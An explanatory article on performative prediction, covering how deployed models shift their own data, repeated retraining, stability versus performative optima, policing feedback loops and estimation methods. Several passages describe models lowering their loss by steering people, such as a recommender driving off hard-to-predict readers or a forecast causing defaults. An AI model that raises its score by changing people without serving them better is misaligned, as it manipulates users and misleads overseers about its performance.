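# Designing machine learning for long-term objectives when deployment shifts the data distribution

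## What happens when a model changes the data it will meet?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and uses to make predictions about new cases. Distribution shift is a change over time in the data the model meets. Much of this change has nothing to do with the model, but some occurs because people act on its predictions and their actions end up in the next batch of data. This part is called induced shift, or "auto-induced distributional shift" in some papers. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes or people they are about. Induced shift matters most when a system is meant to do well over months or years, because the effects of its output have time to build up.

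Standard training leaves no room for such effects. In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a developer collects examples, each a pair z = (x, y) of features x (a borrower's income and debts, say) and an outcome y (whether the borrower repaid). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one example. Training then looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

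E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D,

where D is the distribution from which examples come. The formula takes D to be the same before and after the model goes into service, and the same whichever model the developer picks. For a forecast of eclipses that is harmless. For a forecast that reaches the people it is about, it may well be false.

### A jam, a loan and a feed

Suppose a navigation service predicts that a side road is the fastest way home and sends every driver down it. If enough drivers follow the prediction, the road jams and the prediction turns out wrong. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent traffic from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Outdated information makes the problem worse. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) describes a simulation in which drivers choosing between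 two routes saw the latest travel times on each. An even split would have left no driver with a reason to switch, but all the cars crowded onto one road for a while and then onto the other.

In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a raised risk of default. The bank responds with a high interest rate, and the heavier payments make default more likely. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of a credit card that made up 15% of all first-time formal loans in Mexico. The default rate was 19% over 26 months, and cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered it by 2.5 points. The cut had no effect on the newest borrowers, while losing a job had an effect seven times as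 large as the cut. On this evidence, the feedback loop exists but is modest. A default forecast can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to cost, so a higher rate drives them away and leaves the lender with a riskier pool.

Recommendations can change what users choose to follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of the social network X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users kept following the conservative activists they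 had found through the algorithm even after switching it off. This may be a change of taste or only of habit, but in either case a model trained on these users next month will learn from people whom the earlier model helped to shape.

### Induced shift, outside drift and forecasts that defeat themselves

Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that learns from summer data and then meets snowy roads. The snow would have fallen without the algorithm, so this is outside drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) makes the same distinction in a hospital. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever the hospital does, whereas a predictive triage system may itself alter when and how patients arrive. The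 distinction depends on whether the data would have changed if nobody had deployed the model, which a log of incoming data is not enough to determine. If a lender's default rate rises after a new model goes live, the cause may be a recession, the lender's own interest rates or both.

Induced shift can push outcomes towards the prediction or away from it. The loan forecast is self-fulfilling and the route forecast is self-defeating (or "self-negating"). Fybish and Susnjak give two medical examples with higher stakes. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A model that predicts a return to hospital may prompt a follow-up visit that prevents the return. Accuracy is a poor guide for auditors trying to tell which model did good, because the death forecast looks excellent while the readmission forecast looks like a false alarm.

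Induced shift can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. According to *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016, later updated), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, forward collision warning alone cut such crashes by 27%, and automatic emergency braking, where the car brakes without waiting for the driver, cut them by 50%. Krueger and colleagues consider this shift welcome because it serves the designer's goal of fewer collisions. A news recommender that scores well because it has driven off the readers whose clicks were hard to predict has also changed its own data, but in a way nobody wanted. The recommender has an influence incentive, meaning that it can raise its score by changing people instead of serving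 them better.

### From economics to machine learning

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act rather than describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie brought the idea into the study of markets. A 2003 article by MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, quoted in *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024), argued that option pricing theory succeeded because it pushed the market to conform to its predictions, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

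*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that predictions can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that invalidated it. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must cross the line on which outcome and forecast are equal, and the forecast at that crossing is correct after publication. Suppose voters in an election favour the underdog, so that R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.2ŷ. A published forecast of 60% for a candidate produces 48%, but a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%. The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but not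 that the resulting outcome is good.

For decades, machine learning researchers paid little attention to how a model changes the data it will meet. Computer scientists did study special cases, such as strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a better decision. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists this work as a forerunner, along with research on fairness and drift. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general framework in a 2020 paper.

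### The distribution map and performative risk

Their main device is small. In place of one distribution D they put a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that gives the data distribution resulting from deploying the model with parameters θ. Every candidate model has a distribution of its own, and the sensible place to judge a model is there. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

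PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The objective differs from that of ordinary training only in that θ appears in the distribution as well as in the loss. The usual theory no longer applies, because changing the model changes the data used to evaluate it, and the developer seldom knows in advance how the distribution depends on θ.

A model's error can fall even as its predicted probabilities become less accurate, as in this biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast for a video app with invented numbers. Half of the viewers are fans of a certain kind of video and half are not. Before the app intervenes, fans watch such a video with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others, so the best choice on the old data is θ = 0.2, which matches both probabilities exactly. Its average squared error is still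 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because a correct probability doesn't determine which viewers will watch. The app then uses the predictions to promote the video to fans and hide it from the others, which moves each group's probability by 0.2θ, or 0.04, to 0.74 for fans and 0.26 for the others. Every prediction is now off by four percentage points, but the performative risk, which is the average squared error on the data that results from using the model, is lower at 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.04² = 0.194 because the viewers have become easier to predict.

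Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can lower its loss: learning, which improves its fit to the current data, and steering, which moves the data to where losses are smaller. In the example, learning leaves a loss of 0.21 and steering reduces it by another 0.016. Ordinary training has no term for steering, so a developer who looks only at the loss would attribute the whole improvement to a better model. Performative risk counts both effects. A developer can aim for its minimum, called the performative optimum, or settle for a stable model, which is already the best fit to the data it produces.

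The basic map describes induced shift and nothing else. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside drift by writing the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time regardless of the model, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its share of the overall data distribution. The formula reduces to the original framework when αₜ = 0, and the model has no influence on the data when αₜ = 1. Most deployed systems presumably fall between these extremes.

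### Counting later results

The map also does not depend on history, so deploying the same model always yields the same data. But people are affected by what came before, and the effect of a deployment can depend heavily on their state, meaning whatever about a person or population carries over from one period to the next.

A hypothetical news app runs for two weeks. In the first week it can lead with a sensational story, which draws 500 clicks, or a sober one, which draws 400. The sensational story disappoints readers, so the app can get at most 200 clicks from them in the second week, compared with 400 after the sober story. A myopic objective counts only the immediate result of each action, so the sensational story scores higher, 500 to 400. A long-term objective also counts later results, including those caused by changes in people, so the sober story scores higher, 800 to at most 700.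 Even with perfect predictions of the first week's clicks, a myopic system would still choose the story with the lower total.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such choices. At each step, a learner observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, after which the state changes. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value function gives the expected total future reward under a given policy, starting from a state or from a state and a first action. In the news example, the sensational story is worth 500 + 200γ and the sober one 400 + 400γ, so the sober story is worth more when γ exceeds one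 half. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic objective. Practitioners commonly pick a value close to 1, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Performative prediction is a special case without memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the action as the choice of model to deploy and the distribution map as the environment. Perdomo and colleagues accept this translation but think it discards structure that makes the problem tractable.

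Companies and researchers use randomised A/B tests to measure how a system affects people. They randomly assign users to version A or version B, so that on average the groups differ only in what they see, and then compare outcomes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test at the retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers got the company's recommender and a control group of 5% saw popular items instead. The recommender led to more searches and clicks and made customers more likely to buy. Such comparisons assume that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. Route advice breaks that assumption, because sending half of a city's drivers down a side road changes the traffic for the other half.

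The result of a test also depends on what users experienced before it began. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm on shifted an index of users' views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while turning it off had no comparable effect. An earlier test on Facebook and Instagram only turned the algorithm off and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a result does not show that an algorithm has no influence, because people who have already followed the accounts it suggested are still influenced by it after it is turned off.

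## Does retraining on fresh data solve the problem?

The usual response to distribution shift is to collect newer data and retrain the model. When the shift has an external cause, like snow on the roads, this works as long as new data arrive faster than the world changes. Induced shift is harder to correct this way, because deploying the new model will change the data too.

Repeated retraining, formally repeated risk minimisation, follows the rule

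θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

When a developer retrains, the data come from the old model and stay fixed during the search for a new one. If the search returns the model already in service, that model is stable, and retraining again on the same data won't change it. Finding the performative optimum requires judging each candidate on the data its own deployment would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability with a single model by deploying it, refitting on the resulting data and seeing whether the parameters change. To check optimality, the developer would have to compare the model with every other candidate on data that those candidates would have produced, most of which nobody has seen.

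### A coin that leans towards its forecast

The video-app example was based on the biased coin of Perdomo and colleagues, which is simple enough that both models can be worked out exactly. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts this probability as ½ + θX. The strength of the pattern that exists without any forecast is μ, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The calculation here uses μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. The two values of X are symmetric, so only X = +1 needs to be followed.

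Before anyone uses a forecast (θ = 0), the coin comes up 1 in 80% of tosses, and ordinary training on those tosses gives θ = 0.3. Deploying that model raises the rate to 83%, so its forecast of 80% is too low. Retraining gives θ = 0.33, then 0.333, and so on. Each round applies the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, which brings θ ten times closer to μ/(1 − ε) = 1/3, the value at which retraining no longer changes θ.

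The performative risk, with squared error as the loss, is

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.375.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | Rate it produces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.1420 |
| Stable model | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.1389 |
| Performative optimum | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.8375 | 0.1375 |

The stable model's forecast is correct, while the optimum's is almost four percentage points too high. The optimum still has a lower loss than the stable model, because its forecast error adds 0.0014 but steering the coin toward more predictable tosses removes 0.0028. If the coin stood for a group of borrowers, the optimum would overstate their risk of default, and it would score better partly because the higher forecast led more of them to default.

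Retraining also moves a model away from the optimum. A developer who deployed the optimal θ = 0.375 and then retrained in the usual way would get 0.3375, and after a few more rounds would be back at 0.333. Reaching the optimum and staying there requires methods that estimate how the data respond to the model, which retraining does not do.

### Why retraining settles when reactions are weak

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under a condition on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity ε, which bounds how far the data move when the parameters move:

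W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other. The loss is β-smooth if its gradient (its slope in the parameters) changes by at most β when either the parameters or a data point move by one unit. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards, with a slope that grows by at least γ per unit of distance. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

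The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, a distance Δ apart.

1. Their data lie at most εΔ apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. By smoothness, the average slope of the loss at any fixed candidate differs between the two sets of data by at most βεΔ.
3. At the candidate that best fits the first set, the slope on that set is zero (leaving aside the edges of the parameter range). On the second set, the slope there is therefore at most βεΔ.
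4. In a bowl whose slope grows by at least γ per unit, a point with so small a slope lies within βεΔ/γ of the bottom. The bottom is the model that best fits the second set.

So the two refitted models are at most (εβ/γ)Δ apart. When the factor εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.1, which gives the tenfold improvement per round seen above. With a factor of 0.99, ten rounds could leave about 90% of the original distance.

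The stable model is also near the optimum when reactions are weak. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.042.

When ε is not small compared with γ/L, the bound leaves room for very bad outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to worst cases in which a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. For example, let the loss be ½θ² − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let every data point be at z = 0.8θ. Then β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, so the convergence theorem applies. Each refit sets θ equal to the current z, which multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ converges to zero. But the performative risk is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.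 Retraining therefore converges smoothly to the worst model available, and nothing in the retraining log would look wrong.

### When retraining alternates for ever

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that none of the conditions can be dropped. Their simplest counterexample has a single forecast θ between 0 and 1 and squared error as the loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a school district gives extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating is below one half, and that all pupils graduate with the help and none without it. If the district forecasts 0, every pupil gets help and graduates. The district then retrains and forecasts 1, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the next forecast is 0 again. The loss is 1, the maximum, in every round, while a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25. No stable model exists in this example. The sensitivity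 condition fails because a tiny change in θ across the threshold moves the outcome from 1 to 0, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

Jumps like the one in this extreme example are common. Doctors treat patients above a risk cutoff, and schools help pupils who fall below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff the schools use. Any cutoff rule of this kind breaks the assumption that similar models produce similar data.

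Without strong convexity, retraining may also never converge, however small ε is. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y at εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range unless y is zero. It is −1 when the current θ is positive and +1 when it is negative, so retraining alternates between the two forever unless it starts at exactly zero. Strong convexity alone does not guarantee convergence. With the loss ½(θ − z)² and data at z = −θ, the constants ε, β and γ all equal 1, so ε is exactly at the limit γ/β, and a model that starts at 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever.

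### Applicants who adjust to the model

These are worst cases, and retraining might work better on a real population. Perdomo and colleagues tested it in a simulation of strategic classification among loan applicants. The data came from a credit-scoring competition on Kaggle and included ten features for each of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could alter three features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

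Each simulated applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against the cost of change, and picks the new features x′ that maximise

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The solution is x′ = x − εθ for the three features that can change, so everyone moves by the same amount in the direction that improves their score. A higher ε means that people can change their features more easily, and ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem. By design, the changes are gaming and don't affect anyone's likelihood of repaying.

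Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was below γ/β. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step towards the best fit each round instead of refitting completely, also settled at small values of ε, even though none of the tested values met the stricter condition in its theorem. So retraining can settle even when the conditions that guarantee it are not met. In a smaller version of the experiment with two features, retraining ended close to the performative optimum at a low ε and swung back and forth at a high ε.

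The simulation tests how retraining performs when applicants behave as the authors assumed, so it isn't evidence of how real applicants behave. Real borrowers differ in how much they can change, and one who pays down a credit-card balance to improve their score may also become a safer borrower.

In strategic classification, Perdomo and colleagues identify the lender's optimum with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and allows for how the other will respond. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, in which each side does the best it can against what the other is doing now. A lender that only retrains takes the applicants' current behaviour as given, so it never accounts for its own influence on them.

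### Mixing several models

Where retraining fails to find a stable model, a cleverer algorithm probably can't find one efficiently either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task becomes PPAD-complete as soon as εβ/γ rises slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. It stays that hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Developers could raise γ by penalizing large parameters more heavily, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the equilibria that were worth finding.

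Another option is to keep the old data. Suppose the school district fits its forecast to the average of all past years instead of the latest year. Starting from 0, its forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, approaching ½. The forecast is still poor in any single year, because it stays near ½ while either everybody graduates or nobody does. But these two outcomes occur about equally often, so no constant forecast would have done noticeably better over the whole period, and the yearly loss falls from 1 to about 0.25. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* finds that retraining on data from earlier rounds reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest data.

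Farina and Perdomo turned the idea into a general result. They let the institution randomise, drawing a model from a fixed mixture each time it makes a prediction. The mixture is stable if no single replacement model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. To build one, the developer runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight,

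Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

and a no-regret algorithm is one for which Regret(T)/T goes to zero. A mixture that gives equal weight to θ₁, …, θ_T is then stable up to an error of Regret(T)/T, on average over the data.

This needs no assumption about sensitivity because the guarantees of no-regret algorithms hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data to test it on. A population that reacts to the model is at worst such an opponent, so its reactions can be arbitrarily strong or abrupt. Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is convex, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

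The drawback is the number of deployments required. In their follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer algorithm needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments for a model with d parameters and an error of τ, where the earlier method needed a number that grows as a power of 1/τ. That looks practical for a credit scorecard with ten parameters but impractical for a neural network with billions. Neural networks also tend to break the assumption of a convex loss, and the paper includes a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼. In the easier setting of earlier work, where εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of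 the new algorithm's mixture and deploy the result as a single stable model.

A stable mixture may still have a high performative risk, since the guarantee only rules out gains on the data that the mixture produced. The guarantee also holds only on average over everyone the mixture serves. Two identical pupils can receive different forecasts, and different help, because they were randomly assigned different models. The result does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) presents a case in which no mixture meets the guarantee.

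### What survives strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* takes a different route to strong reactions, by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video platform, let f*(x) be the quality of video x, and suppose that average watch time is a·f*(x) + b·h(x), where h is the forecast now in use. A high forecast puts the video in a more prominent place, so it gets watched more. If the platform refits with squared error and a penalty δ on large forecasts, each round gives

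fₜ₊₁ = (a·f* + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, promotion accounts for nine tenths of the response, but each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the forecasts converge on quality. With b = 2 and no penalty, they grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ = 4 makes them settle at a/3 times quality, which is the wrong scale but preserves the correct ranking. Developers normally add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the effect of feedback.

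The ranking is reliable only if promotion affects all videos equally. If b differs between videos, the forecasts settle at values that mix quality with how well each video responds to promotion. The proof also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. Retraining can't reveal the quality of a video that the platform has stopped showing.

### When predictions decide where anyone looks

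Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied what happens when that requirement is not met. Some police forces use software to predict crime from past incidents and decide where to send patrols, which then discover new incidents. In the simplest model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on A's record and a black ball for each on B's. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the area that matches its colour and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime. The record changes over time, but the true crime rates stay the same.

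Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would send the officer to B on 52% of days. Instead, B's share of the urn tends to 100%, whatever the starting record. Each area's pile of balls grows in proportion to its own size, like two savings accounts paying 10% and 11% interest, and the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all of the money. If the two rates are equal, the urn's split still doesn't reliably approach 50/50. It depends on the initial balls and on early luck, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

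The final state is stable under retraining. Almost all patrols go to B, so almost all new records come from B, and refitting the model on them changes nothing. The police would see that the model's predictions match its data, and would have no record of what they were missing in A.

Residents report crimes from both areas wherever the officer is, which weakens the effect. Ensign and colleagues set up the urn model with police records and public-health estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should go to the first. When the model counted only incidents that police discovered, the simulated police ended up sending every patrol to the first area. When it weighted reported and discovered incidents equally, the formula in the paper gives about 60%. A third area, picked at random,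 had only 7 recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was nearly two thirds that of the first area.

They correct for this by discarding data. After a patrol discovers a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball has the other colour. If 90% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 90% of days but keeps only 10% of the crimes found there, and goes to B on 10% of days but keeps 90% of the crimes found there. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the extra patrols in A cancel out and the record grows in proportion to the true rates. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The police can apply this filter without access to the inner workings of the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated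 runs of a year each. The filter kept the allocation of patrols around the right proportion, though still with a lot of noise, whereas without it the allocation varied wildly from run to run.

The filter corrects for where officers patrol, but not for which offences they record there. Ensign and colleagues assume that discovered and reported incidents both track the true crime rate, though they acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports do not. If officers record minor offences in one neighbourhood and overlook them in another, the corrected urn will reproduce that difference. The filter also works slowly where patrols are rare, because it can only reweight crimes that somebody has found.

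### Whether an institution should want an equilibrium

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the aim of reaching an equilibrium. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government, they treat a model, the staff who use it and the people it affects as one system that never stops changing. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by a score, for example, the score affects which witnesses get an interview, and therefore which cases turn out to be strong. They conclude that the proper response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking", and that a model should be judged by whether it improves on what the organisation already does. One of their examples is a system for reducing pretrial detention, which its evaluators found led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court service's existing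 rule.

The policing urn example supports much of this. It settles into a bad equilibrium, and someone outside the feedback loop has to ask about area A. A model is also stable only for one distribution map, and a recession or a new law can change that map before retraining converges.

An institution that stays engaged will keep updating its model, so it needs to know what the updates will do. The school district retrains every year on the latest results, yet its forecast is wrong every year. Retraining more often would only make the forecast swing faster, whereas pooling several years of data would reduce the swings. This advice comes from the theory of stable models, and it is useful even to a district that never expects to reach an equilibrium.

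## How can a learner find the model that does best on the data it causes?

To find the performative optimum, a learner has to estimate how the model changes the data, which usually means deploying some models mainly to observe their effects. Even a learner who knew these effects exactly might struggle to find the minimum of the performative risk.

### When the risk has a single valley

Most training methods reduce a function's value in small steps. They reliably reach the lowest point only if the function is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). Even when the loss is convex, the performative risk may not be, because changing the model also changes the data. In the example where retraining settled on the worst model available, the loss was bowl-shaped and the performative risk had the same shape upside down.

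Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, with ε, β and γ as in the theorem on retraining, the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β) and mixture dominance holds. This limit on ε is half the one below which retraining converges, and the upside-down bowl, with ε = 0.8 and γ/β = 1, lies between the two. Mixture dominance compares any model with two others that it lies between. Any fixed predictor's loss on the data the middle model produces must be no higher than its average loss on the data the other two produce, weighted by how close each is to the middle model. The school district's cutoff violates this condition. The coin satisfies it, so their result guarantees that the coin's performative risk has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ = 1.6, which is its exact curvature.

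The loss can stay convex even when people react strongly to predictions. Suppose a forecast of a lopsided election keeps voters at home, which shifts the final margin in proportion to the model's parameters. The forecast error is still linear in the parameters, so the squared error is convex however strongly voters react. Even so, the stable model may perform poorly. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, here with invented numbers, outcomes average 10 and their standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 10, but the optimal forecast is 5. It is too low on average, but it halves the expected squared error because it makes outcomes less volatile.

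### The two terms of the gradient

To move downhill, a learner needs the gradient of the performative risk. Write p_θ(z) for the probability density of D(θ), so that PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns both into averages over data from the deployed model:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)] + E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p_θ(Z)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

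The left-hand average is the ordinary training gradient, or learning term. The right-hand average is the steering term, which is negative in any direction that moves the data towards lower losses.

For the coin, the learning term is 2(θ − μ − εθ) and the steering term is −2εθ. At the stable model, θ = 1/3, the learning term is zero, so retraining stops, but the steering term is −0.067, so a larger θ would still lower the risk. At the optimum, θ = 0.375, the terms are +0.075 and −0.075, which cancel. A learner can compute the learning term from today's data. The steering term also requires ∇log p_θ, which describes how the data would change if the model changed, and a learner can't determine that from a single model's data.

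### How much the learner knows of the map

Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by the access they need to the distribution map.

| Level | What the learner has | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Samples from real deployments, each one costly | Bandit search |
| 1b | A simulator that gives cheap samples for any model | Repeated retraining |
| 2a | A formula for how each data point moves, and samples of unmoved data | Two-stage estimation |
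| 2b | A formula for the whole probability density | Performative gradient descent |

They put retraining at level 1b because it may need many rounds, each with a large sample. In practice no learner is given a formula, so one who wants to work at level 2a or 2b chooses a family of formulas and fits it to samples from real deployments. According to the survey, no known dataset records a distribution map from such deployments. The tests of the methods below therefore use simulated reactions, sometimes added to real records.

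### Estimating the reaction first

Miller and colleagues' two-stage method assumes a location family, in which a model shifts every data point by the same amount, and that amount is linear in the model's parameters θ. Each data point becomes z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is what it would have been without the model's influence and M is an unknown matrix.

1. Deploy n models with randomly drawn parameters, record a data point from each, and estimate M by ordinary least squares.
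2. Deploy the model θ = 0, which has no influence in this family, and collect n unshifted points.
3. On a computer, find the θ with the lowest average loss on the points z₀ + M̂θ, where M̂ is the estimate of M.

In the coin example, the learner can find the best model from two deployments. Suppose it deploys θ = 0.2 and then θ = 0.4, and sees the outcome 1 in 82% and then 84% of cases where X = 1. The rate rose by 0.02 when θ rose by 0.2, so ε = 0.1. Since ½ + μ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82, μ = 0.3. The best model is therefore θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.375, which the learner has never deployed.

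That calculation treats the rates as exact. With 1,000 people per deployment, the standard error of the estimated ε would be about 0.08, nearly as large as ε itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 70,000 people per deployment. Deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 instead would take only about 11,500, because a larger gap between the two values of θ makes ε easier to estimate. But a model with θ = 0 has a performative risk of 0.25, compared with 0.1375 for the optimum, so the more informative experiment gives more people bad predictions.

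The two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters, provided that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data have about as many dimensions as the model. Methods that only try out models and compare their losses need about d²/Δ². Ignoring constants, with ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, the two-stage method needs a thousand samples and the others need a million. In Perdomo and colleagues' loan simulation, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error method was still improving after a million. The two-stage method also did well when applicants reacted far more strongly than the theory allows. However, the simulated applicants shifted their features by a multiple of θ, which is the formula the learner had assumed.

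### Correcting the gradient along the way

In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimate the steering term during training instead of in a separate experiment. Their method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the data follow a density of known form, such as a bell curve, whose parameters f(θ) depend on the model in an unknown way.

1. Start with several rounds of ordinary repeated gradient descent, estimating f from the data after each deployment.
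2. Compare the changes in f with the changes in θ over recent rounds, which gives an estimate of the derivative df/dθ.
3. Use that derivative to compute the steering term, add it to the learning term and take a step.
4. Deploy the new model, collect data and repeat from step 2.

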